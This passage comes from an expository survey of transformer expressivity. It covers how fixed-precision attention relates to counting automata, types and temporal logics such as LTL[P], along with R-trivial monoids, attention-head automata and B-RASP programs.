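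Park and colleagues recover token order from small rounding differences in left-to-right sums. In a format with four significant binary digits, 1.125 + 1.25 + 1.25 gives 3.75, but 1.25 + 1.25 + 1.125 gives 3.5. An attention layer can use this difference to determine which of three distinct tokens comes last. Repeating this for every set of three tokens gives the whole order, except for which of the first two tokens comes first. No such network can determine the order of those two, because x + y and y + x always round to the same number. The result applies to inputs in which all the tokens differ, and it allows a different network for each input length, so it is not an exact match like the one Ahvonen and colleagues prove.

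Even with this order, long runs of equal tokens still saturate. Suppose the input begins with many copies of one token, followed by many copies of another. Park and colleagues prove that if both runs are long enough, changing the last copy of the first token into the second changes the output only at that position. Runs of 12 and 24 tokens are enough in the 8-bit format E5M2, and runs of 3,072 and 6,144 are enough in the standard 16-bit format.

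A transformer that adds from left to right still recognises a regular language. A running total has only finitely many possible values, so an ordinary finite automaton can track it while reading the string. The automaton can do this in parallel for every possible query, highest score and denominator, since there are finitely many of those too. However, the reduction to capped multisets fails for such a transformer, so the proof of the match with Ahvonen and colleagues' logic fails too.

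### One machine per vertex

A CPG-automaton has a copy of the same machine at every vertex and runs for the same number of rounds on every string, whereas an ordinary finite automaton has one current state and takes one step per token.

Two rounds are enough for the running example, in which an a must occur before some b. In the first round, every vertex records whether an a occurs earlier. In the second, every vertex records whether some earlier b recorded an a in the first. The vertex at the end of the string then has the answer, however long the string is.

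The fixed number of rounds also limits what the device can recognise. For example, it cannot compute parity, even on strings of 1s that lie entirely in the suffix. All the 1s start in the same state. After one round, all those beyond the first k positions share a state, because each has k or more identical 1s before it. After two rounds, the same is true beyond the first 2k positions, and after R rounds beyond the first Rk. The device therefore gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of 1s, whereas parity changes with every added 1. A two-state automaton can compute parity because it can change state at every token.

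In the other direction, an ordinary automaton can simulate a CPG-automaton whose whole input is in the suffix. For each round, it stores the capped multiset of the states that the vertices read so far have in that round. When it reads a new token, it uses the stored multisets to compute the new vertex's state in each round, starting with round 0, and adds each state to that round's multiset. This takes finite memory because the number of rounds is fixed and every count stops at k. The counts never go down, so the simulating automaton never returns to a state it has left. This makes it a partially ordered automaton, the kind that Li and Cotterell match with decoder-only transformers.

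## How types of vertices turn an automaton into a formula

The last translation in the cycle goes from a CPG-automaton back to formulas that are true exactly where the automaton outputs a 1. Ahvonen and colleagues work out what information about a vertex's surroundings can reach it in a given number of rounds, write that information as a formula called a type, and sort the types by the state that the automaton ends in. They do this instead of translating the automaton's transition function entry by entry, because the function is a table and nothing in it need resemble a logical operator.

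### The target logic

The logic is two-sorted global past temporal logic, or GPTL⁻. Besides tokens, "not" and "and", it has the two operators that attention computes. The counting global modality G≥k ("at least k vertices satisfy") covers only the prefix, which is the encoder's input, while P covers only earlier vertices of the suffix, which holds the decoder's tokens.

The automaton counts earlier suffix vertices up to k, whereas P only expresses whether there is at least one. Nesting P gives the higher counts. P≥2 φ abbreviates P(φ ∧ P φ), the formula that Li and Cotterell's repair computes, and P≥3 φ abbreviates P(φ ∧ P≥2 φ). This works because the suffix is ordered, so if φ is true at three earlier vertices, the last of them has two others before it. An encoder has no such order, so the logic needs a separate operator G≥k for every k.

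The depth of a formula is the largest number of G and P operators nested inside one another, with P≥k counting as one operator. Its width is the largest k in it. The running example, P(b ∧ P a), has depth 2 and width 1.

### Building types

Types are defined for a fixed width k. The type of depth 0 of a vertex gives its token. For example, over the alphabet {a, b}, the type of depth 0 of an a is a ∧ ¬b. The type of depth d + 1 gives the token and, for every type τ of depth d, separately counts the prefix vertices and the earlier suffix vertices of type τ. A count below k is given exactly, and any other count is given as "at least k". Each type can be written as one formula, since "exactly ℓ" means "at least ℓ, but not at least ℓ + 1".

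The table below shows the types for the string bab in the suffix, with an empty prefix and k = 1, so a type lists what occurs but not how often. The table omits the BOS token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | b | |
| Earlier tokens (depth 1) | none | b | a, b | a, b |
| Earlier types of depth 1 (depth 2) | none | b after nothing | b after nothing; a after b | b after nothing; a after b; b after a and b |

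At depth 1, the end of bab looks the same as the end of ba, because both strings contain an a and a b. At depth 2 they differ, since only bab contains a b after an a.

For any depth and width there are finitely many types. Let T(d) be the number of types of depth d. A type of depth d + 1 consists of one of T(0) tokens and, for each type of depth d, a count from 0 to k in the prefix and another in the suffix. Therefore

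T(d + 1) ≤ T(0) · (k + 1)^(2T(d))

With two tokens and k = 1, the bounds for depths 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 32 and 2⁶⁵ (about 4 × 10¹⁹). The bound for depth 3 has more than 10¹⁹ digits.

Most of these combinations cannot occur in a string. For example, if a string contains a b that comes after an a, it must also contain an a that comes either before the first b or after it. In the example with two tokens and k = 1, only 21 different sets of depth-1 types can precede a suffix vertex once the prefix is fixed. The only relevant property of the prefix is which of the two tokens it contains, so there are four cases. The vertex has one of two tokens, so 4 · 21 · 2 = 168 types of depth 2 occur, again leaving out BOS.

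In general graphs, where a vertex receives information from its neighbours, the number of types does grow explosively with depth. One can create a vertex with any combination of neighbours, so two labels and k = 1 give exactly 2, 8, 512 and 2⁵¹³ types at depths 0 to 3. The proof requires only that the number is finite.

### Vertices of equal type satisfy the same formulas

If two vertices, perhaps in different strings, have the same type of depth d and width k, then every formula of depth at most d and width at most k has the same truth value at both. Ahvonen and colleagues prove this by induction on d.

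At depth 0, the two vertices have the same token, and formulas without G or P depend only on the token. At greater depths, "not" and "and" only combine truth values that already agree. The remaining case is a formula such as G≥ℓ ψ, where ℓ is at most k and ψ has depth at most d − 1. By the induction hypothesis, ψ is either true at all vertices of a given depth-(d − 1) type or false at all of them. The number of prefix vertices that satisfy ψ is therefore the sum of the counts of the types that make ψ true.

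The two vertices' shared type determines each of these counts only up to k, but this is enough to show that either both sums reach ℓ or neither does. If one of the counts is k or more in one string, it is k or more in the other, so both sums reach ℓ. Otherwise, the type determines every count exactly, so the sums are equal. The same argument works for P≥ℓ ψ, with earlier suffix vertices in place of prefix vertices.

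Every formula of depth d and width k is therefore equivalent to a disjunction of types, that is, a list of types joined by "or". Each vertex has exactly one type, which determines whether the formula is true there. The disjunction contains all the types that make the formula true, and it is finite because there are finitely many types.

Such a disjunction can be much longer than the original formula. With an empty prefix, the alphabet {a, b} and k = 1, there are eight types of depth 1, because each of the two tokens can have four possible sets of earlier tokens. The depth-2 type of the end vertex lists which of the eight occur. Of the 21 possible lists, 12 include a b that comes after an a, so P(b ∧ P a) becomes a disjunction of 12 types. The strings bab and baab fall under different types in this disjunction because only baab has an a that comes after both an a and a b, although this difference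 doesn't affect whether an a occurs before some b.

### The type automaton

By a third lemma, two vertices have the same type of depth d and width k exactly when every CPG-automaton that counts up to k gives them the same state in each round from 0 to d.

One half of the proof shows that equal types lead to equal states. In round 0, the state depends only on the token. Suppose the claim holds up to round d, and take two vertices with the same type of depth d + 1. They also have the same type of depth d, because adding up the finer counts gives the coarser ones, so they are in the same state after d rounds. Their shared type also gives the number of visible vertices of each depth-d type, up to k. All vertices of one such type are in the same state, so the number of visible vertices in a given state is a sum over types. By the same addition argument, the two vertices agree on this number up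 to k. The transition function therefore has the same inputs at both vertices and returns the same new state.

The other half requires an automaton that separates any two vertices with different types. Ahvonen and colleagues construct a type automaton, whose states are the types themselves, encoded as bit strings. Every vertex starts in the state for its depth-0 type. In each round, the transition function combines the vertex's token with the capped counts of types in the prefix and the earlier suffix, which are exactly what define the next type. After t rounds, every vertex is in the state for its type of depth t.

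No automaton of width k separates more vertices than the type automaton, because a vertex's state after t rounds in any such automaton depends only on the vertex's depth-t type. The two-round automaton for the running example stores one fact per round, whereas the type automaton stores every fact that two rounds can provide.

### The formula for a state

Let A be a CPG-automaton that counts up to k, stops after round R and outputs B bits. For each state q, define

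φ_q = the disjunction of all types of depth R and width k whose vertices are in state q after round R

If a vertex is in state q after round R, its type is one of those in φ_q, so φ_q is true at that vertex. Conversely, if φ_q is true at a vertex, the vertex has the same type as some vertex that ends in state q, so by the third lemma it also ends in state q. The formula for the m-th output bit is the disjunction of φ_q over all states q whose m-th bit is 1. There are B such formulas, one per output bit, or a single formula if the output is yes or no.

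The definition refers to the vertices of all possible strings, but we don't have to search through them because a type contains everything needed to run A on it. At depth 0, the token determines the initial state. At each later depth, we replace the types in the counts with the states already found for them, add up the counts for each state, cap the totals at k and look up the next state in A's table.

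This step completes the cycle. If A simulates a transformer, the depth R of the resulting formulas grows with the number of layers, and their width is the number at which sums saturate. Writing each P≥k as k nested P's turns them into formulas of GPTL⁻ proper.

The lemmas can also be used to prove that no transformer of this kind can do a certain task. Such a proof needs, for every width and depth, two inputs that have the same type but require different answers. For example, the proof that an encoder cannot test whether its input has more a's than b's uses one input with k + 1 a's and k b's, and another with k a's and k + 1 b's. The capped count of each token is k in both inputs.

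### An example with aab and aaab

Suppose the encoder receives either aab or aaab. The capped token counts are as follows:

| Width | Count in aab | Count in aaab |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | a: at least 2; b: 1 | a: at least 2; b: 1 |
| k = 3 | a: 2; b: 1 | a: at least 3; b: 1 |

With k = 2, an a has the same type of depth 1 in both inputs, and so does a b. More rounds do not distinguish the inputs, because all prefix vertices have access to the same information. Two of them with the same token therefore have the same type at every depth, and the counts at the next depth repeat the counts of tokens. By the third lemma, no automaton of width 2, however many states or rounds it has, can give different outputs for the two inputs if the decoder's tokens are the same. With k = 3, one round is enough to distinguish the inputs, and the formula G≥3 a is true for aaab and false for aab.

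The result changes if the same strings are in the suffix, because each vertex there can access only the vertices before it. At width 2, the formula P(a ∧ P≥2 a) is true at the end of aaab, whose third a has two a's before it, and false at the end of aab. With three rounds, width 1 is enough, since P(a ∧ P(a ∧ P a)) also distinguishes the two strings. A decoder can therefore use extra rounds to count further than k, but an encoder cannot.

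### Characteristic formulas and earlier type automata

Modal logicians have long used formulas of this kind, which they call characteristic formulas. Modal logic describes the vertices of a graph through their neighbours. The formula ◇φ is true at a vertex if φ is true at some neighbour. Graded modal logic (GML) also has operators for "at least k neighbours satisfy φ". *Graded modal logic and counting bisimulation* (Otto, 2019) defines characteristic formulas for GML with the same two parameters as above, the depth and a cap on the counts.

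Otto derives characteristic formulas from a game in which two players compare a vertex of one graph with a vertex of another. In each round, a challenger chooses a set of at most k neighbours of one of the two vertices, and a defender chooses the same number of neighbours of the other. The challenger then picks a vertex from the defender's set, the defender picks a partner for it from the challenger's set, and the game continues from this new pair. The defender loses if the labels of a pair differ, and either player loses if they cannot move. The defender can avoid losing for d rounds, whatever the challenger does, exactly when the two vertices satisfy the same formulas of depth d and width k. A characteristic formula lists the conditions under which the defender has an answer to every challenge.

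The version without counting is simpler. *Invariance and Expressiveness* (Otto, 2026) gives a construction for basic modal logic in which the formula for a vertex has a "forth" part and a "back" part. Another vertex satisfies the forth part if it has a matching neighbour for each neighbour of the original vertex. It satisfies the back part if each of its own neighbours matches some neighbour of the original. Back-and-forth games started with first-order logic, in the work of Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Roland Fraïssé, and logicians have since adapted them to many other logics.

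In *Modal Logic and Distributed Message Passing Automata*, Kuusisto (2013) brought types to distributed automata. He built on work by Lauri Hella and colleagues, who had matched modal logics with distributed algorithms that stop after a fixed number of rounds. In Kuusisto's automata, a vertex receives the set of its neighbours' messages but not how many neighbours sent each one, so his types include only whether a neighbour of each type exists. He defined the type automaton for this setting and proved that two vertices share a type of depth n exactly when every automaton in this setting gives them the same states up to round n.

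These automata can have infinitely many states and need not stop after a fixed number of rounds, so the types that lead to acceptance can be arbitrarily deep. Their disjunction is therefore infinite in general, which modal logic does not allow. In their paper on recurrent graph neural networks, Ahvonen and colleagues added counting to the types but met the same difficulty with exact real numbers, and the logic they matched to those networks allows infinite disjunctions.

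The disjunction is guaranteed to be finite if both depth and width are bounded, but not if only one is. If counts are exact, an automaton can test in one round whether a vertex has a prime number of neighbours, which takes infinitely many types of depth 1. If k = 1 but the number of rounds is unlimited, an automaton can test whether some path leads to a vertex labelled p, which corresponds to the infinite disjunction p ∨ ◇p ∨ ◇◇p ∨ …. A transformer has both bounds, because its fixed number of layers limits the depth and the saturation of its sums limits the width.

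### Comparison with colour refinement

Colour refinement is the standard test of what graph neural networks can distinguish. It first colours each vertex by its label. In each round, a vertex's new colour encodes its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours, so two vertices keep the same colour only if they agree on both. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) recall in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* that networks which add up the vectors of a vertex's neighbours in real arithmetic, and may then apply any function to the result, can distinguish two vertices if and only if colour refinement can.

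A type automaton does the same but caps every count at k. The cap matters once a vertex has more than k similar neighbours. Ahvonen and colleagues give the example of two star-shaped graphs whose central vertex has k neighbours in one and k + 1 in the other, all with the same label. Colour refinement gives the two centres different colours after one round, but no network that counts only up to k can distinguish them. In graphs with at most k vertices, no count can exceed the cap, so the two methods separate the same vertices.

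Colour refinement also differs from types in that a property can depend only on a vertex's colour and still have no formula in GML. One example is having an even number of neighbours, which depends only on the colour after one round but holds for infinitely many colours. Types cap the counts, so there are finitely many of them for each depth, and every property that depends only on the type has a formula.

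Colour refinement is more practical because it uses a number for each colour instead of a formula. A string of n tokens has n vertices, so each round uses at most n colours, even where the types they stand for would be enormous formulas. One can run a type automaton on a single string in the same way, numbering the types as they appear. Size becomes a problem only when one writes a formula that is correct for all strings, because it has to cover every type in advance.

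### Why the formula says little about a trained network

For a realistic model, this formula would be too large to write down. The saturation bound for the standard 16-bit format is 7,168, so two tokens allow 2 · 7,169⁴ types of depth 1, or about 5 × 10¹⁵. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of types of depth 1 has about 30,000 digits even for k = 1. The original 2017 transformer would need depth 31. The construction proves that a formula exists but is not a practical way to find one. More compact translations avoid listing types by naming each state of the automaton and reusing the name.

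Even a short disjunction would not explain how the network works, because it depends only on the outputs, the depth and the width. If two transformers give the same output at every vertex of every string, the construction produces the same disjunction for both at any given depth and width, even if their attention heads do quite different things. Applying the construction to the vectors after an earlier layer would give a formula for each bit of each intermediate number, but these formulas would also be lists of types.

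A readable account would need a further step, which the proof does not provide. In the running example, one would have to notice that a b comes after an a in all 12 types, and that P(b ∧ P a) can replace them.

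## Decoder-only models and temporal logic with only a past operator

A decoder-only model has no separate encoder input, so the prefix in GPTL⁻ is empty and the operator G≥k has nothing to count. This leaves only the operator P, and the resulting logic is called LTL[P].

Li and Cotterell had already proved, by a different method, that a language is definable in LTL[P] if and only if some decoder-only transformer with fixed precision, soft attention, strict future masking and no positional encodings recognises it. In the published version, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), they call this class of models a restricted idealization. Most deployed decoders, by contrast, add position information and let each position attend to itself.

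The construction described earlier translates formulas into networks, using two layers for each P. Translating networks into formulas requires neither distributed automata nor types.

### From network to formula with two variables

Li and Cotterell first translate the network into first-order logic, because an attention score involves two positions and a temporal formula is evaluated at only one. Their fragment, PFO²[<], has just two variables, x and y, and its quantifiers look only backwards: in a formula about x, one can write "there is a y < x such that …". A formula may reuse a variable. For example,

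∃x ( c(x) ∧ ∃y < x ( b(y) ∧ ∃x < y a(x) ) )

means that there is an a, a later b and a still later c. The innermost quantifier can reuse x because the position of the c no longer matters there.

This fragment defines the same languages as LTL[P]. The translation from LTL[P] works as it does for full LTL. In the other direction, we start with a formula ∃y < x φ(x, y). With only two variables, every quantified part of φ is about x alone or y alone, and the condition y < x settles any comparison between them. So φ is equivalent to a disjunction of formulas of the form α(x) ∧ β(y). In each disjunct, we can move α(x) outside the quantifier, which leaves ∃y < x β(y), or P β.

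To translate a network, Li and Cotterell write one formula for each layer, each coordinate and each number f in the format. It is true at exactly the positions where that coordinate equals f. They build these formulas as follows:

1. For the embedding, the formula lists the tokens whose vectors have f in that coordinate.
2. A step with a fixed number of inputs, such as a dot product, a division or a feedforward network, has finitely many possible inputs. The formula lists the combinations that produce f.
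3. The softmax denominator adds up exponentials, which are never negative. In the toy format used earlier, with 0, 1 and ∞, the sum is 1 if exactly one term is 1 and none is ∞. It is ∞ if some term is ∞ or at least two are 1. Larger formats work the same way with a higher threshold.
4. The weighted sum can have negative terms, but at most a fixed number of weights are non-zero (the maximum attention span). The formula lists every combination of that many terms.

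Counting earlier positions requires both variables. "At least two earlier positions satisfy φ" is ∃y < x (φ(y) ∧ ∃x < y φ(x)). The inner quantifier reuses x, which then no longer refers to the position whose query we were comparing with the keys. But there are only finitely many possible query vectors, so we can write a separate formula for each, in which the score of y depends only on y.

### Automata that never go back

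LTL[P] also defines exactly the languages that partially ordered automata recognise. These automata can stay in a state for any number of tokens but never return to a state they have left. The automaton for the running example is partially ordered because its only moves between states are from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) offers an intuition for this. A decoder caches the keys and values of earlier tokens and never removes them. The cache can't be the whole explanation, though, because transformers with unique hard attention also have one and can recognise every star-free language.

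Li and Cotterell turn such an automaton into a formula by writing one for each state, starting with the initial state. The automaton is in a state if it has entered that state and has not left it. In the running example, the formula for state 1 is P a ∧ ¬P(b ∧ P a). This works because the automaton enters and leaves each state at most once. If it could return to a state, the formula would have to express that it has entered the state *since* it last left, which in general requires the operator S.

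Henry and colleagues use the partial order to show that two of these transformers agree on all strings if they agree on all strings up to a certain length. They build a partially ordered automaton that runs both transformers and moves to a special state when their outputs differ. If a string leads to that state, we can delete every token that left the automaton's state unchanged. The shortened string passes through the same states and is no longer than the longest chain of states. So if the transformers differ on any string, they differ on one of at most that length. Henry and colleagues bound this length in terms of the network sizes and the number format, but note that the constants are too large to give realistic numbers at full precision.

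### First token and last token

A transformer of this kind can check whether the first token is an a, but not whether the last one is. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) gives the formula P(a ∧ ¬P true) for the first token, which is true when there is an a with nothing before it. No formula in this logic picks out the last token, because P cannot express that nothing comes between that token and the end.

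The corresponding automata differ in the same way. The automaton that checks whether the first token is an a enters an accepting or rejecting state after reading that token and stays there. The automaton that checks the last token has to switch between accepting and rejecting states whenever an a follows a different token or a different token follows an a.

These decoder-only models also cannot recognise the language of strings made up of copies of ab, because every automaton that recognises it must return to a state it has left. An automaton with n states that never returns to a state can change state at most n − 1 times. On the string ababab…, it must be in an accepting state after every b and a non-accepting state after every a, so it has to change state at every token, which is impossible if the string has n or more tokens.

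This language is bracket matching without nesting, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing bracket. Li and Cotterell's result therefore rules out even very shallow bracket matching, although bracket matching with any fixed limit on nesting depth is star-free.

The limit on the last token applies when a model accepts or rejects a string at the end-of-string symbol. A language model predicts the next token from the vector at the current token, which contains information about that token, so the prediction can depend on it. The prediction cannot always depend on the token before that, because the model cannot always distinguish that token from the other earlier ones.

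Li and Cotterell extend their theorem to language models in both directions. A formula can describe each of the model's output probabilities, and a transformer can reproduce any language model whose next-token probabilities depend on the state of a partially ordered automaton. In this transformer, each state has its own coordinate, and the output layer works as a look-up table.

### Left-deterministic polynomials

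Janusz Brzozowski and Faith Fich showed in 1980 that partially ordered automata have two equivalent characterisations, one using expressions and one using algebra. Li and Cotterell added the connection to LTL[P].

The expressions are built from monomials, which have the form

Σ₀* a₁ Σ₁* a₂ Σ₂* … aₙ Σₙ*

Each aᵢ is a single token, and each Σᵢ is a set of tokens that may occur any number of times between the tokens on either side. A monomial is left-deterministic if no aᵢ belongs to the set just before it, Σᵢ₋₁. Someone reading from left to right can then always tell where the run of tokens from Σᵢ₋₁ ends, because aᵢ cannot be part of that run. A left-deterministic polynomial is a finite union of such monomials that have no strings in common.

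Over the alphabet {a, b, c}, the running example is a single monomial:

{b, c}* a {a, c}* b {a, b, c}*

The three sets contain the tokens that keep the automaton in states 0, 1 and 2. More generally, every path from the start state of a partially ordered automaton to an accepting state gives a monomial. There are finitely many paths because the automaton never returns to a state it has left.

"The first token is b" is written b Σ*, where Σ is the whole alphabet. This expression is left-deterministic because the set before the b is empty. "The last token is b" is written Σ* b, which is not left-deterministic because the set before the b contains b itself, so someone reading from the left cannot tell whether a given b is the last. The expression is right-deterministic, since the last b can be identified when reading from the right.

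### The monoid of an automaton

The algebraic description concerns the effect of whole strings on an automaton. Every string u defines a function on the states, which takes each state to the one that the automaton reaches from it by reading u. Reading one string after another composes their functions. Together, these functions form a monoid, that is, a set with an associative operation and an identity element (here the function of the empty string). For the running example the monoid has five elements:

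| String read | From state 0 | From state 1 | From state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, or c | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ba | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ab | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every longer string has the same effect as one of these. For example, bab has the same effect as ab.

A monoid M is R-trivial if no two different elements can each be turned into the other by reading further tokens. In symbols, sM = tM implies s = t, where sM is the set of all products sm with m in M. In the table, reading further tokens can turn b into ba and ba into ab, but cannot reverse either change. In the monoid for "the last token is a", reading b after a has the same effect as reading b alone, and reading a after b has the same effect as reading a alone, so the two elements turn into each other and the monoid is not R-trivial. A language is definable in LTL[P] exactly when the monoid of its smallest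 automaton is R-trivial.

Brzozowski and Fich also gave an equation for R-triviality: there must be a number K such that (st)ᴷs = (st)ᴷ for all elements s and t. Li and Cotterell use it to show that every LTL[P] language has an R-trivial monoid. They prove that a formula with at most K nested P's cannot distinguish the strings

u(st)ᴷsv and u(st)ᴷv

whatever strings u, s, t and v are. The proof uses up one copy of st for each nested P. If an earlier position in the repeated part makes a subformula true in one string, a position with the same token, in an earlier copy if necessary, makes it true in the other.

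This gives a quick way to show that a language is out of reach. One needs only a choice of u, s, t and v for which, however large K is, one of the two strings belongs to the language and the other does not:

| Language | u(st)ᴷsv | u(st)ᴷv |
|---|---|---|
| Last token is a | abab…ab**a**: yes | abab…ab: no |
| Copies of ab | abab…ab**a**: no | abab…ab: yes |
| Brackets nested at most two deep |()…()**(**: no |()…(): yes |
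| Odd number of 1s (parity) | K + 1 ones: yes if K is even | K ones: yes if K is odd |
| An a immediately followed by a b | acac…ac**a**b: yes | acac…acb: no |

The last row needs an alphabet with a third token. Over {a, b}, any string with an a before a b also has an a immediately followed by a b, so the language is the same as the running example and the transformer can recognise it. When other tokens can come between them, the transformer can still check that an a occurs before a b, but not that the two are adjacent.

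### Building the automaton from attention heads

*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) derives similar limits without using logic. It treats each attention head as a finite automaton that reads the tokens from left to right. For every possible query, the automaton keeps two running totals, one of the exponentiated attention scores (the softmax denominator) and one of those exponentials multiplied by their values (the numerator). The head outputs the numerator divided by the denominator.

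Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the state of a lower layer affects how the layers above it change state. Algebraists call this arrangement a wreath product. Theorems by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes (1965) and by Price Stiffler (1973) describe what one can build by stacking copies of a few very small automata this way. The theorems use semigroups, which are like monoids but need not have an identity element.

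One of these small automata is a latch, which has two states and whose inputs either leave the state alone or move it permanently to the second state. Stacks of latches give exactly the R-trivial semigroups. Another is a flip-flop, which also has two states, but its inputs can set it to either one any number of times, or leave it alone. Stacks of flip-flops give exactly the aperiodic semigroups, which correspond to the star-free languages.

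Nowak and colleagues show that the rounding rule determines which of these a head can provide. They first consider "sharp soft attention", in which the head ignores a token if its exponential is too small to change the denominator. The denominators never decrease, so each token either raises at least one of them or leaves the state unchanged. The head therefore can never return to a state it has left, and transformers built from such heads recognise only languages with R-trivial semigroups, which agrees with Li and Cotterell's upper bound.

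Ordinary floating-point addition does not have this property, because a token can leave the denominator unchanged and still change the numerator. With the numbers from their proof, adapted to the standard 16-bit format, suppose that the denominator has reached 8,192, the numerator is −1, 0 or 1, and the next three tokens each have an exponential of 1:

| Value of the token | New numerator | New denominator |
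|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| −4,096 | 0 | 8,192 |
| 1 | 1 | 8,192 |

The denominator stays at 8,192 because 8,193 rounds back to it. The numerator becomes 4,096 in every case, since 4,095 and 4,097 both round to 4,096. The first two tokens therefore erase the numerator's previous value, and the third writes a 1. The head can repeat this any number of times, so it contains a flip-flop.

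The example also violates two assumptions in Li and Cotterell's proof. The proof assumes a limit on the number of non-zero weights, but here the denominator has stopped growing, so any number of further tokens can each contribute with weight 1/8,192. It also assumes that a sum depends only on how often each term occurs, but here the order of the terms matters.

Even so, ordinary soft attention cannot go beyond the star-free languages. When the same string of tokens keeps repeating, each denominator eventually stops growing. From then on, each repetition applies the same sequence of rounded additions to the numerator. These additions preserve order, so a larger starting total never ends up below a smaller one. If the first repetition raises the numerator, later ones can only raise it further or leave it unchanged, so it eventually settles. The head therefore can't alternate between two values,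 as parity would require, and adding more heads or layers does not help.

Nowak and colleagues prove that transformers with ordinary soft attention can recognise every star-free language, but their proof relies on what they call a free-wiring assumption, which allows the maps inside and between layers to be any functions between the relevant finite sets. They do not show that actual weight matrices and feedforward networks can always implement the functions needed. Without the assumption, the star-free languages are only an upper bound on what these transformers can recognise.

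LTL[P] is therefore the right logic for sums in increasing order, as in Ahvonen and colleagues' model, but may be too weak for sums from left to right. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, similarly shows that one type of recurrent network cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic, but can with unsigned integers, which wrap around to zero when they overflow.

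### Changing the attention or the mask

Li and Cotterell also show that replacing soft attention with average hard attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the highest-scoring positions, does not change what the transformer can compute. There are finitely many possible scores, so a formula can express that a position has the highest score by ruling out the higher ones. Conversely, the construction for P already gives equal weight to the highest-scoring positions, so it works for both kinds of attention. Unique hard attention, which selects a single position, is stronger and gives all of LTL.

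Letting each position attend to itself makes the model weaker, according to Li and Cotterell. Their example is the language of strings that begin with bb, which is definable in LTL[P] because a formula can require a b with exactly one position before it, also containing a b. Under the usual mask, position 1 attends only to itself and position 2 attends to two identical vectors. The average of two identical vectors is the same vector, so the two positions remain identical in every layer and the network cannot distinguish the second b from the first.

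This argument assumes that averaging copies of a vector always returns that vector, which underflow can prevent. Suppose a head gives equal weight to all visible positions and every value is f, the smallest positive number in the format. The head outputs f at position 1. At position 2, both products are f/2 and round to 0, so the output is 0 and the positions differ. Ahvonen and colleagues use this effect for counting. The proof that the usual mask is weaker therefore does not apply to networks that round every product before adding it. Li and Cotterell's upper bound does not depend on this argument, because a formula that can count earlier positions up to a threshold can include the present position in the count. Under their rules for sums, LTL[P] can therefore still express everything that networks with the usual mask can compute.

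## How hard attention, attention windows and position information change the logic

LTL[P] describes decoders with soft attention, no attention window and no position information. Changing any one of these can change the logic, and sometimes the old and new logics each define languages that the other cannot.

### Unique hard attention and B-RASP

A head with unique hard attention gives all its weight to the highest-scoring position, and a fixed rule breaks ties by picking either the leftmost or the rightmost position. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, studied transformers with such heads, strict masks and no positional encodings. They proved that strict future masking with the rightmost rule is enough to recognise every star-free language, and hence every language definable in full LTL. Adding leftmost heads,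 unmasked heads or heads that attend only to later positions does not enlarge the class.

Their proof uses a small programming language, B-RASP, as a stepping stone between networks and formulas. Its only data are Boolean vectors, which hold one truth value per position, like the columns of the feature matrix in the construction for P. A program starts with one vector for each token and builds new ones with two operations. The position-wise operation combines existing vectors using "and", "or" and "not". The attention operation has the form

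R(i) := ▶ⱼ [ j < i, C(i, j) ] V(j) : D(i)

At each position i, this operation finds the rightmost earlier position j that meets the condition C and copies the truth value V(j). If no earlier position meets C, the result is the default D(i). Replacing ▶ with ◀ selects the leftmost such position instead.

One attention operation is enough for "since":

(φ S ψ)(i) := ▶ⱼ [ j < i, ¬φ(j) ∨ ψ(j) ] ψ(j) : false

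The head attends to the most recent position where φ is false or ψ is true. If ψ is true there, φ has been true at every position since, so φ S ψ is true. If ψ is false there, φ is also false there and ψ has not been true since, so φ S ψ is false. The table shows this for b S a, which is true when an a has been followed only by b's. For this formula, the head attends to the most recent token that is not a b. The last row shows what the leftmost rule would give, with wrong values in bold.

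| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | b | a | b | |
| Rightmost earlier non-b | none | a | a | c | c | a | a |
| b S a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same operation, leftmost rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **1** | 1 | 1 |

B-RASP can also check that brackets are balanced and nested at most two deep, which is impossible in LTL[P]. The program first marks each opening bracket that is immediately followed by a closing bracket, along with that closing bracket. These are the two inner pairs in (()()). The program then checks that the next unmarked bracket after each unmarked opening bracket is a closing one, and that the previous unmarked bracket before each unmarked closing bracket is an opening one.

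Another program by Yang and colleagues does associative recall. The input alternates letters and numbers, and for each number the program must output the number that followed the previous occurrence of the same letter. In a3b2b1a2, the answer at the final 2 is 3. One operation records the letter just before each number. A second finds the most recent earlier number with the same recorded letter and copies it.

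### From B-RASP to networks and formulas

To turn an attention operation into a network, Yang and colleagues write the condition C(i, j) as a list of alternatives, at most one of which can be true. Each alternative combines a fact about i with a fact about j. The query holds the facts about i and the key holds the facts about j, so their dot product is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Hard attention selects a visible position even if every score is 0, so the construction adjusts the values to return the default in that case.

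The reverse translation needs no rounding. A hard attention head passes on information from only one position, so with one head per layer, each new vector depends on the old vector and at most one other. With two tokens, the first layer can produce at most 2 · 3 = 6 different vectors, because the other vector is either one of two or absent, and the second layer can produce at most 6 · 7 = 42. These numbers grow quickly with depth but do not depend on the length of the string. The star-free theorem therefore holds even for exact real numbers, whereas the match between soft attention and LTL[P] depends on fixed precision.

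To get from B-RASP to LTL, Yang and colleagues first make the condition depend on j alone. They do this by writing a separate operation for every combination of truth values at i, which can make the program exponentially larger. An attention operation with the rightmost rule then becomes the formula

(¬C S (C ∧ V)) ∨ (¬P C ∧ D)

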